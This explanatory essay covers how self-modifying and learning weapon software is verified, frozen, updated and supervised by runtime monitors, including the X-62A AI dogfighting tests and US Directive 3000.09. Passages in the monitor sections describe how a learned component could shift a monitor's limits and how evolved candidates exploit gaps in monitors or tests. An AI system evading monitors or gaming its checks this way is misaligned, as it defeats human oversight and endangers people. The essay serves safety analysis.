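A proof can also cover versions that do not exist yet, if the program can change only in limited ways. For example, a drone might adjust its steering by overwriting the number in a single instruction that caps its turn rate. If the only code that can write to that instruction reduces any number above 30 to 30 before writing it, engineers can prove that the cap never exceeds 30 degrees per second, however often the drone changes it. They could not prove this if the drone were free to replace the whole routine.

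A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine code while the program is running, so it produces instructions that nobody has seen before. *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (Myreen, 2010) proves such a compiler correct for a small language with eight kinds of instruction. One of the paper's examples finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger, so 12 and 8 become 4 and 8, then 4 and 4. Myreen did not verify the machine code for this example separately, because the proof guarantees that the generated code gives the same result as the original program for every program in the language that runs to completion.

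Myreen also had to model the processor's instruction cache, a store of recently read instructions. After a program overwrites an instruction in memory, the processor may keep executing the old copy in the cache. A logically valid proof that ignored the cache could therefore be wrong about how the real machine behaves.

The compiler is guaranteed only to translate a program faithfully. Given a program that steers towards a school, it will correctly produce machine code that does the same. Tools for proving more than this about self-modifying code are still scarce. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026), a student project, extends an existing tool to programs that alter parts of their own instructions. It verifies a toy program in detail, but only sketches a proof for a realistic hot patcher, software that repairs another program while that program is running.

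### Proofs about neural networks

Learning in use usually changes a network's weights and leaves the code alone. Verifiers for neural networks typically prove a property of one network, with one set of weights, over a bounded set of inputs. A very small network shows how they work. It has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and its output is:

max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each of the two terms can be as high as 1, so a quick estimate gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove this. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least y, the second term is 0, and if y is larger, the first term is 0. The output is therefore at most 1 in both cases, which proves that it never exceeds 1.5.

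Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good verifiers rule out most of them early. In 2017, researchers at Stanford analysed an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, with 45 networks of 300 such units each. They proved that most of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. They also found inputs that violated some other properties.

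By 2025, the benchmarks in the field's annual competition included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But network size is a poor measure of progress, because the properties being proved differ so much. The collision-avoidance networks had five inputs with clear physical meanings, so a proof could cover a whole class of encounters. For an image classifier, a proof usually addresses whether tiny changes to one picture can alter its label. It might show that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 1% will never make the network relabel a given photograph of a bus as a tank. That proof would not cover the same bus in snow, or any other bus. If the network had already mislabelled the bus as a tank, the verifier could also prove that such small changes would not correct the error.

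The proof also no longer applies once the weights change, unless it covered a range of weights. A weapon that learns in flight would therefore have to run the verifier after every adjustment or keep its weights within the range the original proof covered.

### Evolution with a prover in the loop

Evolutionary search exploits gaps in its tests, and an automatic solver can find those gaps. In 2017, Krawiec, Błądek and Swan introduced counterexample-driven genetic programming, which runs candidate programs on a set of tests and passes promising ones to a solver. The solver either proves that the candidate meets the specification for all inputs or finds an input on which the candidate fails. The search then adds that input to its tests and continues.

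Suppose the search has to evolve a function that keeps a drone's planned position x between 0 and 100 km along a road. Positions inside that range must stay as they are, and positions outside it must move to the nearer end. The search might go like this:

| Candidate | Tests so far | Tests passed | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 1 of 1 | Fails at 101 |
| min(x, 100) | 50, 101 | 2 of 2 | Fails at −1 |
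| max(0, min(x, 100)) | 50, 101, −1 | 3 of 3 | Proved for every x |

Ordinary evolution could have stopped at the first or second candidate, because each passed every test that existed at the time. In experiments on standard synthesis problems, Krawiec and colleagues found that their method typically reached correct programs faster than the alternatives and used fewer tests.

*AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines evolution with language models. It turns a description in ordinary English into a C program and a formal specification. A candidate gets one point if the verification software accepts its form, and another if the software proves that the code meets the specification. The language model combines pairs of candidates and revises others using the verifier's error messages, for up to five generations.

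At its best, the system produced proofs for 90.36% of 68 small problems from two collections, compared with 85.36% for the best existing method. When the descriptions stated what a function should do without the technical conditions, one model's success rate on a set of 12 problems rose from 65% to 88.33%. In a separate test with another model, removing the evolutionary stage cut the success rate from 75% to 25%.

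That last comparison overstates the benefit of evolution, because removing evolution also removed most of the attempts. Luo and colleagues also tested a simpler method that showed the model its errors and asked for corrections, with a similar limit on the number of attempts. Averaged over all the models, evolution beat this method by only about six or seven percentage points. Much of the benefit seems to come from the verifier's feedback, whether or not the method uses a population.

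A more serious problem is that the same model writes both the program and the specification, while the score measures only whether they agree. One of the functions had to find the largest number in a list. If the specification said only that the result must be at least as large as every number in the list, a program that always returned the largest integer the computer can store would satisfy it. The specification in the paper rules out this program by also requiring the result to be in the list, but a program that satisfied either version would have received the highest score. The same kind of omission allowed GenProg to produce a sorting program that always returned an empty list.

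A candidate can also become provable by assuming more. In Luo and colleagues' example, one candidate became provable after it took several lines from another, including a condition that the list is not empty. The condition was reasonable, but the proof does not cover empty lists, and other code now has to ensure that the program never receives one. In a weapon, an evolved program might become provably lawful by adding the condition that every object it receives is a military target, so someone would have to read the assumptions as carefully as the conclusions.

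### The cost of proof

HACMS, the DARPA programme that Roff contrasted with learning weapons, provides the best evidence that proofs can protect a military aircraft. Between 2012 and 2017, its researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used verified components, including seL4, an operating-system kernel that isolates a computer's other programs from one another. Professional hackers then had access to one part of the helicopter's computer and several weeks to attack the rest, but they could not break out of that part to disrupt the flight controls.

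This evidence applies to weapons better than most because it involved a real military aircraft and skilled attackers. But the proofs covered properties such as the separation of programs, not whether a flight decision was wise, and the software did not modify itself.

Such proofs have taken a lot of work. The original seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and verifying it took around 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or roughly half a working day for each line of code. At this rate, verifying a 100-line rewrite would take one person about ten weeks. That is acceptable for an annual update but too slow for a drone that has just encountered an unfamiliar jammer.

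AI could change this, because a proof checker can verify a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. Luo and colleagues' system needed only about ten language-model calls per problem with the strongest model they tested. These were 2025 models, so the results probably understate what current ones can do. The evidence on how much labor AI would save is still indirect, though. Luo and colleagues counted calls, not engineers' hours, and their problems were single textbook-style functions. A flight-control program has many interacting parts, and a change in one can invalidate what engineers have proved about another. Even if proofs took less work, people would still have to decide what to prove.

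### What a specification can express

A proof shows that a program satisfies a formula, so it helps only if the formula correctly expresses what people want. Some important limits on a weapon are easy to state exactly. For example, it must not fire outside a given area, after a given time, more than a given number of times, or after an operator has cancelled the mission. Even these limits depend on accurate inputs, as with the jammed munition that met its specification but struck the wrong place.

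Proving that a program will never attack a civilian is much harder, because there is no agreed formula for identifying civilians from camera footage. Civilian status can depend on what a person is doing and why. A farmer and a fighter may carry the same tool along the same road, and a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack while doing so. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. But it does not define a unit for measuring the two, and experienced commanders can disagree about the same strike.

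Developers can replace a word such as "civilian" with something measurable. For example, they might prove that the weapon never fires when its recogniser puts the probability that the target is civilian above 1%. If the recogniser then gives a school bus a 0.5% probability of being civilian, the weapon may fire at it and the proof remains valid. Such a proof is still useful because it rules out one kind of software fault, but it doesn't show that the recogniser's probabilities are accurate. An evolutionary search that used the proof as part of its fitness function might favour recognisers that give low probabilities, because they would let the weapon fire more often.

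The American computer scientist John Regehr proposed that software may evolve if people can treat it as a black box and verify its correctness from outside, but that program logic people must understand, analyse and maintain should not. Engineers could evolve the valve timings of a car engine, for instance, because they can measure whether the engine runs well. Regehr thought it would be a terrible idea to evolve a repair to a compiler, whose parts depend closely on one another. He had first considered allowing evolution only in software that is not critical, but decided that this was the wrong distinction.

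A weapon, unlike an engine, faces an enemy who searches for the conditions under which it fails. An outside check on its software would therefore have to hold for every input that the enemy could create, which favours a proof over a set of measurements. An evolved route planner could meet that standard if a verified check rejected every route that left the permitted area. An evolved target recogniser could not meet it, because only another recogniser or a person can check whether a vehicle is civilian.

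## Freezing, controlled updates and runtime monitors

Engineers cannot prove that a target recogniser identifies objects correctly, and a proof about a learned component usually stops being valid when the component changes. They therefore rely on less ambitious safeguards. They can freeze the software at release, or allow updates only after people have tested and approved each new version. They can also leave the software free to change and add a runtime monitor, a simple, separately verified component that overrides the software when it is about to cross a set limit. A weapon can combine all three safeguards.

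### Freezing

Developers freeze evolved or trained software by ending the search or training, choosing one version and running the acceptance tests on exactly that version. They then have to ensure that every weapon carries it. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file. Changing even one bit gives a different hash, so a technician can check a munition by comparing the hash of its software with that of the tested version.

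Freezing guarantees that the test results apply to the software in the weapon. This answers Roff's objection to learning weapons, but it doesn't improve the tests. Freezing Feldt's braking programs, for example, would not have made them any less dangerous.

Developers can also freeze too little of the software. A recogniser's weights may be fixed while its detection threshold or a tracker's running estimates keep changing, and a hash of the weights file would not reveal this. If the software has to update these values during a mission, developers can at least reset them to the tested starting values before the next mission.

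Frozen software can still respond to its surroundings. Many autopilots use gain scheduling, in which engineers work out in advance how strongly the controls should react at each speed and altitude, and store these gains in a table that the autopilot uses in flight. An X-15 with such a table could have lowered its gain as the air thickened without detecting its own oscillations, and testers could have tried every value beforehand. But unlike the MH-96, gain scheduling requires engineers to know the aerodynamics and the aircraft to measure its speed and altitude reliably.

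### Learning software in civil aviation

Civil aviation has settled on freezing, at least for now. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA, examines adaptive control and AI algorithms and the obstacles to certifying each kind. It traces the difficulty with adaptive software to a basic idea behind certification, that engineers should completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates.

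*Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* finds a similar assumption in DO-178, the standard for software on civil aircraft. Engineers write requirements, derive tests from them and compare each output with the expected one. If an aircraft drifts five degrees off course in given conditions, a frozen autopilot should always make the same correction. A learning autopilot's correction also depends on what it has learned since take-off, so a tester has no single expected output to compare it with.

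Jacklin (2008) wrote in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that no flight controller that truly learned had reached commercial use after five decades of research, and blamed the certification process. A later FAA report on verifying adaptive software still described its use in aviation as limited.

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, takes the same position on newer forms of machine learning. Its March 2024 guidance covers models "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning. Aviation engineers grade software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only below grades A and B. These grades don't apply to target selection in a weapon, but a mistake there can kill, so it would presumably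 be graded A or B, where EASA does not yet accept even frozen models.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a training-industry press article, quotes the agency as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Models must learn offline, and new versions must be introduced through controlled, documented changes. The proposal is not yet binding. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

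In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no person present. Neither addition requires learning in use, because reinforcement learning can take place entirely before release. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to approve systems that act on their own decisions no earlier than 2035 if people can override them, and no earlier than about 2050 if people cannot. An autonomous weapon with no supervisor most resembles the second group.

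None of this binds armed forces, since EASA does not regulate military aircraft. It is also weak evidence that learning in use is dangerous, because it mainly shows that regulators have no accepted way to establish that such learning is safe. Freezing is only a small disadvantage for an airline because air behaves the same from one year to the next, whereas a counter-drone system may face a new type of drone every few weeks. For a weapon, the disadvantage of freezing depends on how quickly its developers can approve the next version.

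### Controlled updates

An update process can begin with a change envelope, an agreement about what updates may alter and how much worse they may make anything. People should settle it before there is an update to judge, because it is tempting to relax a standard that an otherwise attractive version fails. An envelope for a vehicle recogniser might contain these terms:

- An update may change the recogniser's weights but not the firing limits or the code that enforces them.
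- Accuracy in each type of terrain may not fall more than one percentage point below that of the first release.
- On an agreed set of images, the new version may not label more civilian vehicles as targets than the first release did.
- The recogniser must process each image within 50 milliseconds.

An update that breaks one of these terms isn't necessarily bad, but it needs a full evaluation, as if it were a new weapon.

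Developers check the terms with regression tests, which compare each update with both the first release and the previous version so that small losses can't add up unnoticed, as they could in the self-adjusting detector. Testers should add a new case whenever the weapon makes a mistake in the field. They also need to hide some cases from the developers and replace those cases from time to time.

Next, the new version can run in parallel with the old one. It receives the same camera images during real missions, and the system records its answers but does not act on them. If the two versions disagree about 1% of 10,000 vehicles, analysts have 100 cases to examine instead of 10,000. This method cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make. It also suits recognition much better than steering. If the old program turns right where the new one would have turned left, the test cannot show how the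 new one would have handled what lay to the left.

When the new version has passed its tests, the responsible official signs it digitally. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the weapon checks it before installing the file. As long as the key stays secret, a valid signature shows that the file comes from the approved source and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. The update may still be faulty, and a thief with the key could send a harmful version to the whole fleet.

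Rollback means restoring the previous version if the new one fails in use. It works only if someone notices the failure, which may take a long time when the evidence is a destroyed vehicle behind enemy lines, and it can't undo an attack. An enemy who has found a flaw in version 3 would also like to reinstall it over version 4, and version 3's signature is still valid. Weapons can be built to reject any version older than the one they have, but that also prevents their owners from rolling back. One solution is to reissue version 3 under a new number and signature, after removing the flaw or deciding that it matters less than the fault in version 4.

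### The X-62A flights

The best public example of rapid updates on a military aircraft is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used programs trained by machine learning (AI agents) to fly it in dogfights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those flights. That averages about 4,800 lines per flight, but it doesn't show how many separate updates there were.

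In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements. In these, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which put them just over a second apart if that was their closing speed.

Before each stage of live flying, the teams tested their agents in simulation. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tests of the software alone, followed by simulations that included the hardware. The Pentagon said the team had also found new ways to train and test agents for compliance with safety limits and combat training rules "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning that nobody had proved the agents would comply.

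The fast pace was acceptable because the team did not change the aircraft's safety system. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. According to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*, the experimental software runs alongside the original flight control computer and does not replace it. So the team only had to show that a bad agent could not endanger the aircraft before the trips or the pilot took over, not that each new agent flew well.

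Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that every test had been low-risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. Officials told the Air Force Research Laboratory that during the 12 flights of December 2022, engineers could switch algorithms in minutes and could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours.

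The safety pilots could disconnect the AI independently of the automatic trips. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it covers only the dogfights, and an automatic trip could have ended an AI agent's turn without anyone using the switch. There were also too few flights, and the software changed too often, to establish how reliable any one version was.

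The evidence applies only partly to weapons. The tests used a real fighter in violent manoeuvres, which makes them more relevant than most civil research. But the trips protected the aircraft and did not limit whom it attacked, and an autonomous munition has no pilot to take over. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* also points out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries, so the flights provide little evidence of how the agents would cope with deception. People updated the agents between flights, which puts the programme on the second step of the scale of change.

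In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft while AI agents responded to a simulated threat. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. FlightGlobal notes that a safety pilot is always on board when the aircraft flies autonomously.

The missile-evasion flights mentioned earlier came next, and Lockheed Martin announced them in February 2026. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that engineers tested updates in hours and then sent them to the aircraft. Students at the school also assessed new algorithms that monitor whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation. The Aviationist found it unclear whether the project involved many rounds of training and flying or only one.

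The Air Force is now adding radar and other sensors to the X-62A (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing*), which should allow tests in which agents have to work from imperfect information. The aircraft may also get software that learns in use. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes X-62A flights with an adaptive control system and says that the next version will correct control errors through online learning. The safety trips would then have to deal with software that changes from minute to minute during a flight, as well as between flights.

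### How a runtime monitor works

The safety trips are runtime monitors. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the classic form, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has a complex, high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple one that engineers understand well, and a switch between them. ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017, describes a similar arrangement for aircraft.

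Runtime monitors are appealing because engineers need to verify only the simple parts of the system. At the pace of the seL4 proofs, a monitor of 500 lines would take one person a little over a year to verify, while a flight program of 100,000 lines would take more than 200 years. The monitor also doesn't depend on how the complex controller reaches its decisions, so an evolved program that nobody can read is no harder to supervise than a handwritten one.

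A monitor repeats four steps, many times a second. Suppose an uncrewed ground vehicle must not leave a permitted area:

1. Sensing: the monitor measures the vehicle's position and speed, preferably with its own sensors.
2. Prediction: it calculates where the vehicle would end up if the brakes came on now.
3. Switching: if the predicted stopping point has reached the boundary, it disconnects the complex controller.
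4. Fallback: the simple controller brakes the vehicle to a halt.

The prediction step determines how early the monitor must act. If the vehicle travels at speed v, takes time t to react and then brakes at rate a, it needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 30 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the vehicle covers 15 m before the brakes act and 900 / 12 = 75 m while braking. The monitor must therefore act at least 90 m before the boundary. Other conditions give very different distances:

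| Situation | Speed (m/s) | Reaction time (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 0.5 | 6 | 15 + 75 = 90 |
| Slower computer | 30 | 1.0 | 6 | 30 + 75 = 105 |
| Wet ground | 30 | 0.5 | 4 | 15 + 112.5 = 127.5 |
| Twice the speed | 60 | 0.5 | 6 | 30 + 300 = 330 |

A monitor set for dry ground would act 90 m from the boundary even in the rain. The vehicle would then cross the boundary at √(900 − 2 × 4 × 75), or about 17 m/s, and stop 37.5 m beyond it. If the measured position can also be wrong by 5 m, and the monitor checks it only ten times a second, the monitor must act 98 m from the boundary even on dry ground, adding 5 m for the error and 3 m for the vehicle's travel between checks.

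A fixed-wing drone can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to be a turn. If it flies straight at the boundary at 30 m/s and can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s², its turning circle has a radius of 30² / 6 = 150 m. The same reaction time adds 15 m, so the drone needs 165 m, nearly twice as much as the ground vehicle needs. It then has to keep circling inside the area.

### A monitor on a fighter

No short formula predicts the path of a fighter in a hard turn. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor for the X-62A that simulates the path instead. Engineers supply a model of the aircraft, a function that measures how far it is from breaking a limit, and a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. The monitor repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately and ran for T seconds:

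safety margin = the smaller of (a) the lowest distance from any limit during those T seconds and (b) the margin by which the aircraft ends in a safe final condition

A safe final condition is one that the backup controller can maintain indefinitely. Singletary and colleagues give a theorem that the aircraft can safely reach such a condition as long as the safety margin is not negative. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the real controls respond more slowly than the simulated ones, for instance because of damage, the aircraft may not be able to reach a safe final condition.

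This monitor also blends the pilot's commands with the backup manoeuvre instead of switching abruptly between them. The blend depends on a number λ. At 0 the pilot's commands pass through unchanged, and at 1 the backup manoeuvre replaces them. The monitor increases λ as the margin shrinks. Blending lets an aircraft operate close to its limits, where a monitor that switched completely would keep interrupting. But it also makes the combined behaviour harder to analyse, because the unverified controller keeps some influence almost up to the limit.

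The monitor was tested in 14 scenarios over five flights. It enforced limits on acceleration, maximum and minimum altitudes, a geofence (a boundary defined by coordinates) and combinations of these. No limit was broken in any scenario, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break one. A pilot doing this is a good substitute for a misbehaving AI agent, although a pilot may not try everything a learned controller would. The monitor supervised only people in these flights. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), used a different monitor to supervise a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation.

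Designers can also use more than one monitor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test in which one monitor supervises a neural network and the aircraft's own safety trips are a second. The test plan allows flights only in daylight, in good weather and in scenarios agreed in advance. It requires the system to be safe only if the aircraft ahead manoeuvres within reasonable limits. These conditions are sensible for an experiment, but an enemy would not keep to them.

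### Limits a monitor can enforce

A monitor can enforce a limit if it can reliably measure whether the weapon is about to cross it and has a safe way to respond. Several of the limits that governments have discussed in the UN talks meet this test:

| Limit | What the monitor measures | Enforceable? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | Position | Yes | Jamming or false GPS signals |
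| Time allowed for the mission | Elapsed time | Yes | A clock that resets after a power failure |
| Speed or altitude | Motion and air pressure | Yes | Faulty sensors |
| Number of engagements | Signals to fire | Yes | Weapons that share a quota but lose contact |
| Only military targets | What the object is | No | Needs the same uncertain recognition |
| No excessive harm to civilians | Who is nearby, and the value of the attack | No | Needs recognition and human judgement |

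Some limits are easier for a monitor to enforce than others, regardless of their importance. A limit on the number of engagements is easy to enforce because the monitor can be placed on the wire that carries the firing signal and block the fourth signal if the limit is three. To enforce a rule against attacking civilians, the monitor would need its own system for recognising civilians, which would make it too complex to verify.

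A second recogniser can still help as a check. Suppose each of two recognisers mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for targets, and the weapon fires only if both identify a target. If their errors are independent, the weapon will mistake only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of civilian vehicles for targets. If they always make the same errors, the rate stays at 2%. Recognisers trained on similar pictures probably fall somewhere between. The check also makes the weapon miss more real targets. If each recogniser finds 90% of them and their misses are independent, the weapon will accept only 81%.

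If planners know where the hospitals are, they can store the coordinates and the monitor can block any shot at them, as it would block a shot outside the permitted area. This protects buildings if the list of coordinates is up to date, but it doesn't protect an ambulance, or a school that moved into a warehouse after the last update.

### When the monitor fails

A monitor can intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose it makes ten checks a second, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. That gives 36,000 checks an hour and a false alarm about every 28 hours. If the vehicle approaches the boundary too fast only once in 1,000 hours, there will be about 36 false alarms for every real alarm. Crews who lose missions to false alarms will want to loosen the limits or switch the monitor off.

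The monitor could wait for three alarms in a row before responding. This nearly eliminates false alarms from random noise, but it delays the response by 0.2 s, which adds 6 m to the stopping distance at 30 m/s. Waiting does not help when a jammed receiver gives wrong positions for minutes at a time. An enemy could also cause false alarms on purpose to protect a target. If false GPS signals make a munition appear to be outside its permitted area, the monitor will call off the attack.

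The fallback can be dangerous too. A ground vehicle may stop on a railway line. A munition that abandons its attack might blow itself up, crash or fly home with a live warhead, and any of these could kill people away from the target. Obeying one limit can also mean breaking another, as when an aircraft climbs to stay above its minimum altitude and exceeds its maximum.

Late in an attack there may be no safe fallback left. A missile that can accelerate sideways at 50 m/s² can move its point of impact by ½ × 50 × 2² = 100 m if it has two seconds left, but by only about 6 m if it has half a second. Once too little time is left to divert the missile, a monitor can't call off the attack, even with perfect information. Recovery takes time even with a pilot on board. Gray said that after a safety trip on the X-62A, things still seem to get worse before they slowly improve.

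A monitor is unreliable if the component it supervises can change it. A self-modifying program can do this directly if the limits are stored in memory it can write to. A learned component can also do it indirectly. If it estimates the vehicle's position and the monitor relies on that estimate, an update to the component can move the boundary the monitor enforces without changing the monitor itself. Designers can prevent this by giving the monitor its own computer and sensors, storing the limits where only an approved update can change them, and routing the firing signal through the monitor.

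If the monitor is active during the evolutionary search, selection may favour candidates that race towards the boundary and rely on the monitor for routine stops, although it is meant for emergencies. The developers could subtract points for every intervention, but this would also reward any candidate that crosses the limit without the monitor detecting it, much as Ofria's programs got past his screening test. To catch such cases, the developers need a separate record of where each candidate went.

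An approved update can also make the monitor's limits wrong without changing the monitor itself. If a new version of the vehicle carries a heavier load and can brake at only 4 m/s², a monitor that still acts at 90 m will let the vehicle cross the boundary. The change envelope should list the assumptions behind the monitor's limits, such as top speed, weight and braking rate, and require engineers to recalculate the limits whenever an assumption changes.

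## National testing and approval rules

Change envelopes and runtime monitors protect people only if someone has the authority to refuse a weapon that lacks them. In the United States, that authority comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not mines or cyber weapons.

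### Two reviews by senior officials

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering in the development review and the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment in the fielding review.

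Early research needs no senior review, because formal development begins only after a preliminary design review. Fielding covers any operational use, so a service can't avoid the later review by calling a weapon a prototype and sending it to war. These are the main things the reviewers have to verify:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
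| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under such conditions |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Correction | Not on the list | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
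| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

An evolved steering program on a chip that nobody can rewrite would fail the review's correction requirement because nobody could repair it, even though its test results would stay valid indefinitely. The directive favours software that stays fixed between updates and that people can replace quickly.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. A weapon that attacks equipment to defend a base, a crewed ship or a deployed drone is also exempt if an operator supervises it and can stop it. Aegis would probably qualify when it shoots down missiles aimed at its own ship, as would many counter-drone guns. The makers of these weapons have shown the most interest in continual learning, so the senior reviewers may never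 see the systems closest to learning while in use.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews for other weapons too. The directive's testing requirements, which cover every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, still apply, and the military departments must still carry out a legal review. But under a waiver, senior officials no longer check that the tests took place.

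Outsiders can't see how strictly the reviewers apply these rules. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked which weapons had gone through the process, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss any particular system.

### What the tests have to establish

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. This is more demanding than a civil standard in one way, because testers must consider an enemy. But they can't calculate how many trials they need until someone sets a maximum failure rate.

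The directive assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, rather than avoiding all risk by never firing. That is reasonable for a weapon, but it leaves open who decides what is acceptable and whether the figure will be public.

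The directive does not distinguish evolved software from software that people write or train, but two of its requirements would be difficult for an evolved program to meet. Testing must include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, which selection tends to produce when programs can exploit a gap in the simulator. The weapon's technology must also be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Developers could make the program auditable by keeping the fitness function, the random seeds and a log of every candidate. Explaining the program is harder because nobody designed it. The word "appropriate" qualifies this requirement, so reviewers could accept a good record of the search instead of an explanation of the program.

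### Applying the directive to a weapon that changes daily

The directive's paragraph on changes applies after a weapon's initial operational tests, in which military users try it under realistic conditions. Any further change must undergo "appropriate" verification, validation and testing to make sure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. This is a regression test, although the directive doesn't use the term. Testers should use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible.

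The tests must also identify any new operating states. Each new or revised state needs additional testing, as instructed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent office for judging whether weapons work. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may have to repeat its operational tests.

The directive never mentions machine learning. The closest it comes is a requirement that tests confirm engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's "autonomy algorithms" on new input data. That requirement presents fast change as desirable and does not cover changes that the weapon makes itself. People often summarise the directive as requiring new tests when machine learning changes a weapon's operating state, which is a plausible interpretation of its rules.

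Whether learning creates a new operating state depends on a very short definition: "A variable or vector reflecting the status of the system." Suppose a munition adjusts the weights of its recogniser every night. Testers could interpret the definition in at least three ways:

| Interpretation | Effect of the nightly change | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Operating states are modes, such as searching, tracking and attacking | No new state, so testers only check the safety features | A much less accurate recogniser can have the same modes |
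| Operating states include every stored value | A new state every night, with additional tests each time | Position and fuel are also values, so every second of flight would create a new state |
| Learning is part of normal operation | No change to the system at all | The original tests mean little unless they covered the learning |

The literal definition fits the middle row best, but nobody could follow it, so testers have to choose a narrower one. The directive contains no guidance on how to choose.

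The rule about moving between states has a similar gap. It refers to a "state transition matrix", a table that describes a system's ability to move from one state to another. When the self-adjusting detector's threshold drifted, the detector accepted almost twice as many objects. This didn't change the table if it only records whether the weapon can go from tracking to attacking. But the weapon might need full operational tests again if the table records how often that happens, because that figure nearly doubled.

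Even the strictest interpretation may be feasible to follow for software that changes between missions. If all the munitions receive the same nightly update, a hundred computers could simulate 2,995 engagements in an hour. If a hundred munitions each learned something different, testers would need about 416 computers running day and night, which a defence ministry could afford. However, full operational tests with troops and real equipment could not happen every night.

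Software that changes during a mission doesn't fit the procedure at all, because nobody can test the new version before the weapon uses it. The directive does not state that tests must come before use, but later tests could hardly protect anyone. The sensible solution would be to test whole missions, as described earlier, and approve the learning rule together with its limits. The directive neither requires nor forbids this.

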